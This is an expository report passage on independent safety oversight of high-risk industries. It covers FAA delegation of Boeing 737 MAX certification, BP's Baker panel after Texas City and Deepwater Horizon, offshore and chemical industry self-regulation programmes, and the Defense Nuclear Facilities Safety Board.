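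MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

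Information about the redesign reached one part of the FAA but not the others:

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | 2016, because the redesign affected its tests |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's delegated work | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | After the first crash |

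Boeing argues that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff watched the new version in flight. Both claims are consistent with the table. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or notify the office that oversaw its delegated work. The FAA's test pilots did not pass on what they knew, so the agency was partly responsible for the failure.

#### Which findings the FAA gave away

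The FAA had at first kept responsibility for approving the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, one covering the stabiliser and the other the automatic flight controls. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it sent back the flight controls analysis for corrections and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

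The FAA might have missed the danger even if it had kept both approvals. Its draft review after the first crash found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. The agency had the authority to refuse the certificate, but its specialists lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

#### What Boeing's representatives noticed

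Two of Boeing's representatives raised concerns about MCAS, but neither concern reached the FAA. In December 2015 one asked by email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, another questioned whether pilots could counteract them. Boeing looked into the second concern, decided that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Both crashes involved a single faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activations.

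This supports the main argument for delegation, since people inside Boeing knew enough to see the problem. But they raised it with colleagues who had a schedule to keep, and who explained it away. The representatives' job was to decide whether the aircraft met the rules, and it wasn't clearly their job to tell the FAA when an aircraft that met the rules still worried them.

### How much of the certification Boeing did

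Press reports often state that Boeing did 96 per cent of its own certification. The New York Times published this figure in 2019, attributing it to an FAA official and describing the position by 2018. It refers to Boeing's work in general and to the year after the MAX was approved, so it does not measure how much of the MAX Boeing certified. The House committee's report gives figures for the MAX itself, taken from the Department of Transportation's inspector general:

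| Figure | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 87 (32%) | MAX certification plans delegated to Boeing | 2013 |
| 79 of 91 (87%) | MAX certification plans delegated to Boeing | November 2016 |
| About 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft | 2018 |

The best figure for the share of MAX plans that the FAA delegated is therefore 87 per cent. This figure counts all plans equally, however much each matters to safety. The FAA could have delegated that share safely if it had kept the right 13 per cent and understood them. The rise from 32 per cent is more worrying, because the FAA gave up work it had originally thought it should do, including some work on MCAS.

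### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit. Of the more than 520 who replied, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 80 per cent of those had perceived it more than once. Among all respondents, 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as Boeing's experts and as the FAA's representatives. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee, which printed Boeing's slides in a hearing record.

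People often misquote these figures. Business Insider reported that 29 per cent of engineers had felt pressure, but in the House report that is the share who feared consequences. The House report is inconsistent about the 39 per cent: in one passage these employees "perceived potential" pressure, while in others they believed they had experienced it. As Bloomberg notes, the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it does not show that 39 per cent of the people who certified the MAX felt pressured.

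If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, only about a third replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else felt pressure, about 200 people acting for the FAA did. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later pointed out that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report pressure, but that would not have helped anyone who was afraid to report it.

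In a 2015 settlement over quality and compliance problems, the FAA made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in the ODA unit would not advocate for the company. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included undue pressure on representatives. The same year, the FAA interviewed 32 of the unit's roughly 1,400 members, and 11 voiced concerns, according to Aviación al Día (2021). HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* quotes an engineer saying that designers "don't listen and keep pushing".

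Boeing later hired Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor, to run a new survey. In 2022 he sent it to just over 1,000 engineers in the unit, and 71 per cent replied, a much higher rate than in 2016. The Spokesman-Review reports that 24 per cent were concerned about retaliation for speaking up. Soltes said that about 20 per cent is typical of large multinational companies. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because most employees of large companies do not make safety findings for a government.

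### Whether government engineers would have done better

Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death on roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. The FAA delegated certification throughout that period, so delegation was at least compatible with very safe flying.

But the record is little evidence about the ODA system in particular, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, and most airliners flying in those years had designs older than the system. There were some warning signs in newer aircraft. The FAA grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after batteries on two of the planes caught fire or gave off smoke. A former FAA engineer testified that, during certification, a colleague had proposed a steel container for the batteries. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the choice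 to Boeing's unit, which decided against a container. The FAA required one after the two incidents.

Taking decisions back from Boeing would not have been enough either. The committee found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the cables that control the MAX's rudder. With the same managers, the FAA might still have approved the MAX even if it had had more engineers. When the FAA surveyed its safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the true share could be quite different.

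The case for some delegation is therefore strong, because the FAA cannot replace 1,500 specialists and would lose knowledge if it tried. The version that Boeing had in 2016 is much harder to justify, because representatives could have kept their jobs at Boeing while the FAA chose them, spoke to them regularly and protected them from their managers. Under the older system, the FAA had already chosen the representatives and spoken to them regularly.

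The FAA also could not rely on catching mistakes afterwards. In February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that airlines would already be carrying passengers on the aircraft by then.

### The 2020 law and its expert panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the power to approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, prohibited supervisors from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. These provisions deal fairly directly with what went wrong on the MAX.

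The Act also required an outside panel to examine how companies with delegated powers manage safety, which in practice meant Boeing's airliner business. According to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, the panel's members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. The FAA did not convene the panel until March 2023, more than two years after the law passed, and it finished in February 2024.

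The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Senior managers and other employees viewed Boeing's safety culture differently, and employees doubted they could report problems openly without retaliation. Boeing's written safety procedures looked right, but they were complicated and changed constantly, so staff were often confused about their role. The panel also criticised Boeing for paying too little attention to how pilots interact with aircraft systems, which had been central to the MCAS failure.

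Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit by then, and the panel found that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's members. Managers could still retaliate against them through pay decisions and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough.

The panel could not make Boeing change, but it said the company should produce an action plan within six months and share it with the FAA. The report's force came more from events than from the panel's authority. In January 2024 a door panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and investigators found that bolts had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Act did not require the panel to investigate particular accidents, but its members wrote that quality problems that became public during their work had increased their concern.

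### Boeing's powers in 2026

Even after a design is approved, each new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the plane matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its wider authorisation, which covers findings about designs.

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing's staff issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, with its own inspectors issuing the rest. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could resume issuing all of them (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA explained that both groups had been making similar findings, and said its inspectors would now have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

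Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it gave the FAA a baseline for Boeing's results. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, so the results may not show how strict they will be once it ends. The test also covered only finished aircraft. That would help with a problem like the one in 2017, when a representative knew that a required cockpit alert did not work on most MAXs and did not tell the FAA, but it would not have helped with MCAS, because the dangerous feature was part of the approved design.

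The FAA has kept other controls over Boeing's factories. After the door-panel accident, it limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. Boeing has since set up another 737 assembly line, but must complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

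## Oil and chemicals: BP's independent panel and two industry programmes

Boeing had to cooperate with an expert panel because Congress had passed a law requiring one. In 2005 the oil company BP paid for a similar panel without any legal obligation, after an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP gave the panel extensive access and let it publish its conclusions. In 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters.

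After the spill, offshore companies set up an audit programme that borrowed some ideas from INPO. Chemical manufacturers had started their own programme in the 1980s, and researchers have since measured how its members performed.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 workers were restarting a tower that separates light petroleum products. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Urgent Recommendation* (2005), the gauge that measured the liquid in the tower and key alarms did not work properly. Less than two weeks earlier, managers had signed a work order acknowledging that the gauge needed repair, but put off the repair until after the start-up.

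Flammable liquid overfilled the tower and escaped through an old vent stack, which released it into the open air instead of sending it to a flare to burn. The vapour exploded. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the release.

The refinery had plenty of earlier warnings. The tower had shown abnormally high pressures and liquid levels in most of its 17 start-ups since April 2000, but nobody had investigated these as near misses. The same vent had released four other large vapour clouds since 1995, none of which caught fire. In 1992 the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had cited a similar vent at the refinery as unsafe, but later dropped the citation. *Changing Business as Usual* adds that 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, and that BP had sought budget cuts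 of 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005.

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine companies or order them to change. In August 2005, after two further serious incidents at Texas City, it urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel. Merritt (2005), in *Statement of CSB Chairman Carolyn W. Merritt*, called this the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history. BP accepted the recommendation on the day the agency announced it.

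BP could legally have refused the review, but a refusal would have looked terrible. OSHA was investigating the explosion, and in September BP agreed to pay the agency a record fine of $21 million. Victims and their families were also suing. The review was therefore voluntary only in a limited sense.

### The terms BP accepted

BP announced the panel in October 2005, with James Baker, a former US secretary of state, as chairman. Most people call it the Baker panel, but its report uses its formal name, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The report includes the charter that set out the panel's powers.

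BP's chief executive appointed the 11 members, and BP's lawyers checked them for conflicts of interest. The panel included a trade union official who monitored refinery safety, a former member of the Chemical Safety Board, a specialist in software safety and a psychologist who had worked on air crashes. Three had run safety or engineering work at large chemical and oil companies. Another was a retired admiral who had been in charge of the US Navy's reactors and was then leading the nuclear industry's trade association.

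BP paid all the panel's expenses, including those for its own staff, lawyers and consultants. BP appointed the members but could not dismiss them. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. BP could point out factual errors in the draft report, but the panel controlled the final text, and BP had to share the report with its workers and the public.

These terms dealt fairly well with the problem of BP paying its own critics. The panel was hired for a single job, so it had no future contract to protect, and its members cared more about their reputations than about BP's goodwill. The terms were weaker in letting BP's chief executive choose the members, since he might have picked people he expected to be lenient, but the report shows little sign of leniency.

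The charter also limited the panel to examining BP's five US refineries and how the company oversaw them. The panel was not to assign blame for past events or look for the specific causes of the explosion, which the Chemical Safety Board was investigating.

### What the panel could see

Panel members toured all five refineries and held a public meeting near each one. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people, about half of them hourly workers and contractors. BP's lawyers stayed out of the interviews with hourly workers but attended those with senior managers. The panel promised workers it would not tell BP what they had said. It had no power to compel anyone to talk or hand over documents, and nobody gave evidence under oath.

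Teams of five or six technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. They checked samples of equipment and records to see whether staff followed BP's procedures or the procedures were merely "paper systems". For Texas City, BP asked the panel to use an audit OSHA had already required under its settlement with the company. The panel agreed, provided its consultants could watch the audit and make further checks.

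The panel's staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. BP withheld legally privileged papers, some papers it considered sensitive, most personnel evaluations and performance contracts, and certain emails. It gave the panel examples or spoken summaries of some of this material, and the panel believed that BP had acted in good faith. But nobody made a general search of BP's emails. This was probably the most serious gap in the panel's access, because internal emails were among the best evidence in the 737 MAX case.

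#### A survey of 10,000 workers

In May 2006 the panel surveyed the whole refinery workforce, including contractors. It wrote its own questionnaire because it could not find a suitable one on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials. Workers said anonymously whether they agreed with each of 65 statements, and the panel promised not to publish figures for any group of fewer than 15 people.

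The survey went to 10,298 people and 7,451 replied, a response rate of 72 per cent, probably about twice that of Boeing's 2016 survey. An outside firm ran the sessions, which began with a video in which Baker encouraged workers to take part, as did the head of the Chemical Safety Board and the president of the main union. The union's support may have helped, since many workers had more reason to trust the union than to trust BP.

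One statement was that workers generally don't bother to report minor incidents and near misses. The percentages who agreed, or tended to agree, were:

| Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 35 | 18 | 47 | 44 | 37 |
| Operations managers | 20 | 3 | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| Contractors | 60 | 56 | 61 | 61 | 60 |

The gap between managers and contractors was large even at Cherry Point, in Washington state, which had the best safety culture of the five. Only 3 per cent of its operations managers thought workers were failing to report problems, compared with 56 per cent of its contractors. The contractors might have been too pessimistic, but a reviewer who spoke only to managers would not have learned of the disagreement.

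The survey could not show whether BP was worse than its competitors, because no other company had used the same questions. The panel admitted this and warned that other companies probably had similar weaknesses.

### What the panel found

The panel's main criticism was that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. The company had worked hard to prevent slips, falls and vehicle accidents, but a refinery can have very few injuries while its pipes corrode and its alarms fail, making an explosion more likely. The panel found significant weaknesses in process safety, the prevention of accidents such as explosions, at all five refineries.

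BP's near-miss records should have worried the company. A company normally has many more near misses than major incidents, but from 2000 to 2005 Texas City recorded an average of 2.3 major incidents a year and only 0.8 incidents or near misses that could have become major. Staff had probably not noticed or reported most of the near misses.

BP also merged the figures from individual refineries as it passed them up the company, so senior executives could not tell from the combined figures which refinery was in trouble. The panel concluded that executives either had not received warnings about particular refineries or had not responded effectively to those they received.

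BP already audited its refineries, but almost entirely with its own employees. They came from other sites, usually stayed for a week and had no formal training as auditors. They focused more on whether a refinery met legal requirements than on whether its safety systems worked. The refinery's manager had a lot of freedom in deciding how to respond, and the same problems turned up in later audits. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, come from other companies and bring different ideas about how to run a plant.

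#### The leaking discs at Whiting

The best example of what outsiders could add came from the Whiting refinery in Indiana. Relief valves there protected a tower from bursting by releasing material if the pressure rose too high. A thin metal disc beneath each valve kept the refinery's fluids out of it, and was supposed to burst first when the pressure rose so that the valve could release it.

A disc bursts when the pressure below it is much higher than the pressure above it. If the disc leaks, pressure also builds up above it, and the disc may not burst when it should, which would make the valve above it useless.

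In March 2006 the panel's consultants read two years of the refinery's quarterly logs and saw that seven of the eight discs had pressure above them. The instructions on the log sheets were to request a repair in such cases, but operators had stopped doing so because the repairs never lasted. In 1998 the refinery had dropped a plan to redesign the system, apparently because of money and time. The engineer responsible for the project lost his job after BP took over the refinery's previous owner, and nobody replaced him.

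In 2005 the refinery's staff had noticed the discs again and planned new valves for the following year, but they did not understand how urgent the problem was. The consultants at Whiting were looking at records that BP already had, but their expertise let them recognise the urgency. The refinery removed the discs within two days of their warning. At Davis-Besse, resident inspectors had also had pieces of the evidence, but nobody had recognised the danger.

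BP's own investigation proposed better checklists and training for these discs. The consultants thought these proposals were too narrow because they did not address why so many people had missed the hazard for so long. Weeks after the refinery checked its other discs, Indiana's safety inspectors reported another failed disc and two faulty pressure gauges.

### Ten recommendations and a monitor

The panel published its report in January 2007, with ten recommendations. It wanted BP's directors and executives to take responsibility for process safety, measure it properly and hold managers accountable for it. It also wanted audit teams from outside BP to inspect each refinery periodically, and senior managers to be told whenever a refinery missed an agreed deadline for fixing a problem. It suggested that BP learn from INPO how to measure performance and share lessons within an industry.

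In its ninth recommendation, the panel said BP's board should appoint an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report every year on whether BP was doing what the panel had asked, and the board would publish the reports.

In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible", although she led the agency that had proposed the panel. Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion* reports that BP's chief executive, John Browne, promised to carry out the recommendations but gave no timetable.

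In May 2007 BP announced that its monitor would be L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive from ConocoPhillips who had served on the panel (BP, 2007). He knew the refineries and the reasoning behind each recommendation. But he had also helped write the plan he was now monitoring, so he was less likely than a newcomer to question whether it was the right plan.

Wilson could not order BP to do anything. In his third report, quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*, he found that the refineries had met virtually all of their 2009 milestones on schedule. BP had developed most of the new systems it needed, but "much work remains" to put them fully into practice.

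OSHA gave a much harsher account of Texas City. In October 2009 it proposed a fine of $87 million, largely because it concluded that BP had failed to correct hazards covered by the 2005 settlement. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay about $50 million over the alleged failures. Wilson and OSHA were measuring different things, and both could have been right, since a company can complete the steps in its improvement plan on time while a dangerous valve still needs work.

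The U.S. Chemical Safety Board was more satisfied in the end. In March 2025, it reported that it had successfully closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from its own Texas City investigation, including all 12 addressed to BP. The remaining one was addressed to OSHA.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing a deep well called Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal in the oil and gas. The cement failed, the crew noticed the rising gas too late, and the rig exploded.

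According to *Changing Business as Usual*, versions of the cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Managers from the three companies communicated poorly about risks and made several decisions that saved time and money, without understanding how dangerous those decisions were in combination. BP's drilling record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent in the preceding years.

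#### Why the Baker panel did not prevent it

The Chemical Safety Board had asked for a review of BP's refineries, and its *CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005) names the five sites. The panel therefore had no reason to examine how BP drilled wells, and Wilson did not monitor drilling either. The panel's remit also excluded BP's pipelines in Alaska, one of which was badly maintained and leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in March 2006, while the panel was at work.

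But the panel had also examined the people who ran the whole company. It interviewed Browne and addressed its first recommendation to BP's directors, who could have applied its lesson about injury rates to drilling without another panel. BP's sustainability review for 2009 still cited a 75 per cent fall in injuries and spills since 1999, alongside its commitment to safety.

BP had already failed to spread lessons from one site to others. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, the chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. The Baker panel found that BP had missed the chance to make company-wide changes, and many of the same failings recurred at Texas City.

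The panel's limited scope, which covered only refineries, better explains the lack of outside criticism of BP's drilling than poor follow-through does. Even if Wilson had persuaded the refineries to carry out every recommendation by 2009, no independent reviewer would have looked at the Macondo well. Poor follow-through better explains why BP's own executives did not see that the panel's findings also applied to drilling. They had a detailed account of how a company can mistake a low injury rate for safety, but they apparently treated it mainly as a problem for refineries.

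A wider remit might not have prevented the blowout. In March 2010, weeks before the accident, outside reviewers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew at Transocean's request. They found the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management. They also found that 46 per cent of the crew thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and they warned that crews on Transocean's rigs probably did not know about all the hazards they faced. The warnings were useful, but a survey of attitudes would not have revealed weak cement at the bottom of a particular well. To prevent the blowout, a reviewer would have needed to see the test results and be able to delay the work.

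The government later imposed outside reviewers on much more of BP. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred the company from new federal contracts, then lifted the ban in 2014 in return for an agreement on safety and ethics. BP (2016) describes changes it made in response to reports by an auditor and an ethics monitor under that agreement. These reviewers had an advantage over Wilson because BP risked losing government business if it broke the agreement.

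### The case for an INPO offshore

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate the spill, and in January 2011 it recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute, modelled partly on INPO. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, argues that the government would never match the industry's expertise or salaries, but that experts from other oil companies could help fill the gap.

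The commission also thought the American industry could improve. From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009.

It did not want the institute to replace regulation. As a warning, it described a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". INPO, by contrast, worked alongside a regulator that could close a reactor.

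#### What INPO had that oil companies lacked

The commission also attributed INPO's success to pressure among chief executives, money for skilled staff and the threat of losing insurance. Utilities ran a small number of similar plants at fixed sites, so evaluators could apply what they learned at one plant to the next.

Oil companies had the money to pay for a safety institute and a shared interest in avoiding another disaster. After the spill, the government temporarily stopped deepwater drilling for every company, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 per cent, according to early reports. The government also owns the oil under the outer continental shelf, so it could have made membership of the institute a condition of drilling there.

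Other conditions were harder to reproduce. Rigs move from well to well, and the rock is different each time. Many companies work on each well, including small producers and contractors. They compete and have technology to protect, so a visiting expert from another company might learn something valuable. Some executives also worried that agreeing on common safety rules could expose them to claims under competition law.

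Unlike the nuclear utilities, offshore companies also had no shared insurer and no duty to help pay for one another's accidents. The law capped a company's liability for most damage from a spill at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken certain rules. A company that left a safety institute would therefore not necessarily have lost its insurance or faced competitors angry that they might have to help pay for its accidents.

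The commission suggested starting with the riskiest wells and using both permanent staff and experts on loan. It also suggested that companies report their audit scores to their directors and insurers, which would have recreated some of the pressure that INPO can apply.

#### The objection to the lobby group

The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote many of the industry's technical standards. API had the expertise, and the government had adopted many of its standards as regulations. But it was also the industry's main lobby group and regularly opposed rules that would have made drilling more expensive.

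Industry representatives told the commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every company could already meet. API had also spent years resisting a requirement for offshore companies to have a complete safety management system, which sets out how a company identifies hazards, maintains equipment, trains staff and investigates accidents. The government made these systems compulsory only after the spill.

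A safety body sometimes has to embarrass companies, which is difficult if it is part of a lobby group that has to keep those companies happy. The group's leaders would have to tell a member that its drilling is dangerous while also defending that member in Congress.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API in 2011. The Center had its own governing board and funding, and companies could join without being members of API. This made it somewhat independent of API's lobbyists, but much less so than the commission had wanted.

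The Center also did less of the reviewing itself than INPO, which sends its own teams. It wrote standards for audits of companies' safety management systems and accredited private firms to carry them out. The company under review hires and pays one of these firms, and experiments on auditor pay in other settings suggest that this can make auditors more lenient.

A 2013 federal rule drew on the Center's standards and required an independent, accredited auditor to lead each audit, although the company's own employees could still be on the team. To keep operating, a company had to be audited every three years after its first audit, even if it left the Center. The regulator received the results and the company's plan for correcting any problems.

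This arrangement is stronger than INPO's in that the regulator gets the audit report and can act on it. It is weaker in that chief executives don't meet to see a grade for each company. An auditor who spends a limited time on a company's management system may also learn little about a particular well, or about decisions made in the last days of a job, as the fatal ones at Macondo were.

#### What its reports can tell us

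The Center has published yearly reports that combine members' figures on serious events, such as deaths and losses of well control, and on how much planned maintenance of safety-critical equipment they completed on time. The maintenance figure can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, as the Baker panel had wanted BP's measures to do. The Center has also collected lessons from incidents and audits and shared them with the industry.

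The reports do not rank or name individual companies, so an outsider cannot tell whether one member accounts for most of the accidents or whether companies with bad audits improved. The membership also changes, so a better total in one year might mean only that a safer company has joined.

The Gulf had no blowout on the scale of Macondo in the fifteen years after the accident. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the Center, because the Gulf had also gone more than thirty years without a major spill before 2010. Companies also changed their equipment and regulators tightened the rules after the accident, and either could have helped. The published totals show that members are willing to share some bad news, but they do not measure how much safer the Center has made drilling.

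### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, soon after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, operating plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

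At first, members mostly assessed themselves. The association could expel a company for breaking the codes, but research cited in *Changing Business as Usual* found that informal pressure mattered more. At industry meetings, executives from leading firms pressed their counterparts to comply. These meetings sound somewhat like INPO's annual conference, but the executives did not have detailed evaluations like INPO's to show them which firms were falling behind.

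#### Members' pollution

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used factories' reports of their toxic chemical releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. The data covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for a facility of its size in the same part of the industry, and gave more weight to more harmful chemicals.

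Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without real penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

Companies choose whether to join, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between audited and unaudited airlines. A chemical company might join because it expects its pollution to become a problem, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

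Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with this using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, so a plant may be in the programme largely because of the company's other plants. The study used the characteristics of those other plants to predict whether a plant would be in the programme, then used that prediction to estimate the effect of membership.

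They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so members had not necessarily increased their pollution in absolute terms, but they were between three and four years behind where they would otherwise have been.

The method works only if a company's other plants do not affect a plant's pollution in some other way. This is a strong assumption because a company might move dirty production from one plant to another. But this study and the earlier one used different methods, and neither found that joining made companies cleaner.

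#### Members' accidents

Pollution is only an indirect guide to whether a programme prevents explosions. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to accidents and got a much more favourable result. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 70 per cent.

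This depends on similar assumptions, and the effect is surprisingly large for a programme with such weak enforcement. Still, the programme plausibly did more about accidents than about pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and damages the whole industry's reputation, while most of the harm from legal pollution falls on other people. A company may therefore welcome advice on avoiding explosions even if nobody forces it to comply. If so, the pollution studies are a better guide to what happens when a safety measure would cost a company more than it gains.

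#### Outside certification

The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, stopped relying on self-assessment and, from 2005, required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The auditors visit each company's headquarters and a selection of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every few years.

This should make it harder for a company to join and then do nothing. But the auditors mainly certify that a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, and a company with such a system can still perform badly. BP had many written systems before the Texas City explosion. Members also hire their own auditors, as offshore operators do.

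The two pollution studies cannot show whether certification helped, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. The Council reports that its members have better worker safety records than the rest of the industry, but well-run companies may be more likely to join. BP had also taken reassurance from its injury rates.

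## A board that can criticise but not command: US nuclear weapons sites

The US Department of Energy owns the plants that build, maintain and dismantle the country's nuclear weapons. Contractors run the plants, but the department writes the safety rules and decides whether the contractors have met them. No outside regulator can close the plants in the way the NRC can close a utility's reactor. Instead, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small federal agency, has a legal right to see almost anything there but no power to order changes.

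Congress created the Board in September 1988. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Cold War urgency had put production ahead of safety, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made lawmakers doubt that the department could police itself. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a department official, also attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public.

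The Board is supposed to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. About 110 staff cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites, including Los Alamos in New Mexico, which handles plutonium, and Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads. The inspectors write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five sites.

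### From a finding to the Secretary's answer

Most of the Board's concerns never become formal recommendations. Its staff raise them on site, or the Board writes to the Secretary of Energy. A letter can include a "reporting requirement", a legally binding demand for a report or briefing by a certain date. In the 2024 fiscal year the Board sent 20 letters with technical reports, and ten of the letters included such a demand.

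These letters can get results. In May 2024 the Board questioned whether air monitors would work reliably in the conditions at an underground waste site in New Mexico. Department of Energy (2026), an annual report to Congress, records the reply that the site's new ventilation system would at first filter all the air and that the contractor would test the monitors.

For broader or more serious problems, the Board can issue a formal recommendation. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the relevant section of federal law, sets out the steps:

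| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Board publishes the recommendation and invites public comment | Promptly after the Secretary receives it |
| The Secretary publicly accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days, or up to 90 if the Board agrees |
| If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board repeats or revises it | No deadline |
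| The Secretary publishes a final decision with reasons and sends it to Congress | 30 days |
| The Secretary sends the Board a plan for whatever he has accepted | 90 days, or 135 with an explanation to Congress |
| The department completes the plan | One year, or longer with an explanation to Congress |

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation in his first answer, the department should finish the work within about 19 months of publication, even if it uses every extension before the final year. He can declare an accepted recommendation impracticable because of its cost or its effect on the weapons stockpile, but he must tell the president and Congress. If the Board believes there is an imminent or severe threat, the president, not the Secretary, decides whether to accept the recommendation.

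The Board cannot set safety rules, fine a contractor or stop work. It also has no say over the safety of the weapons' design, the Navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives.

### One recommendation at Pantex

On 20 February 2019 the Board issued Recommendation 2019-1 on possible accidents at Pantex that the plant's safety controls did not adequately cover. The department accepted it and wrote a plan. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that the department did not consult the Board's staff while drafting the plan, although it had usually done so for such plans.

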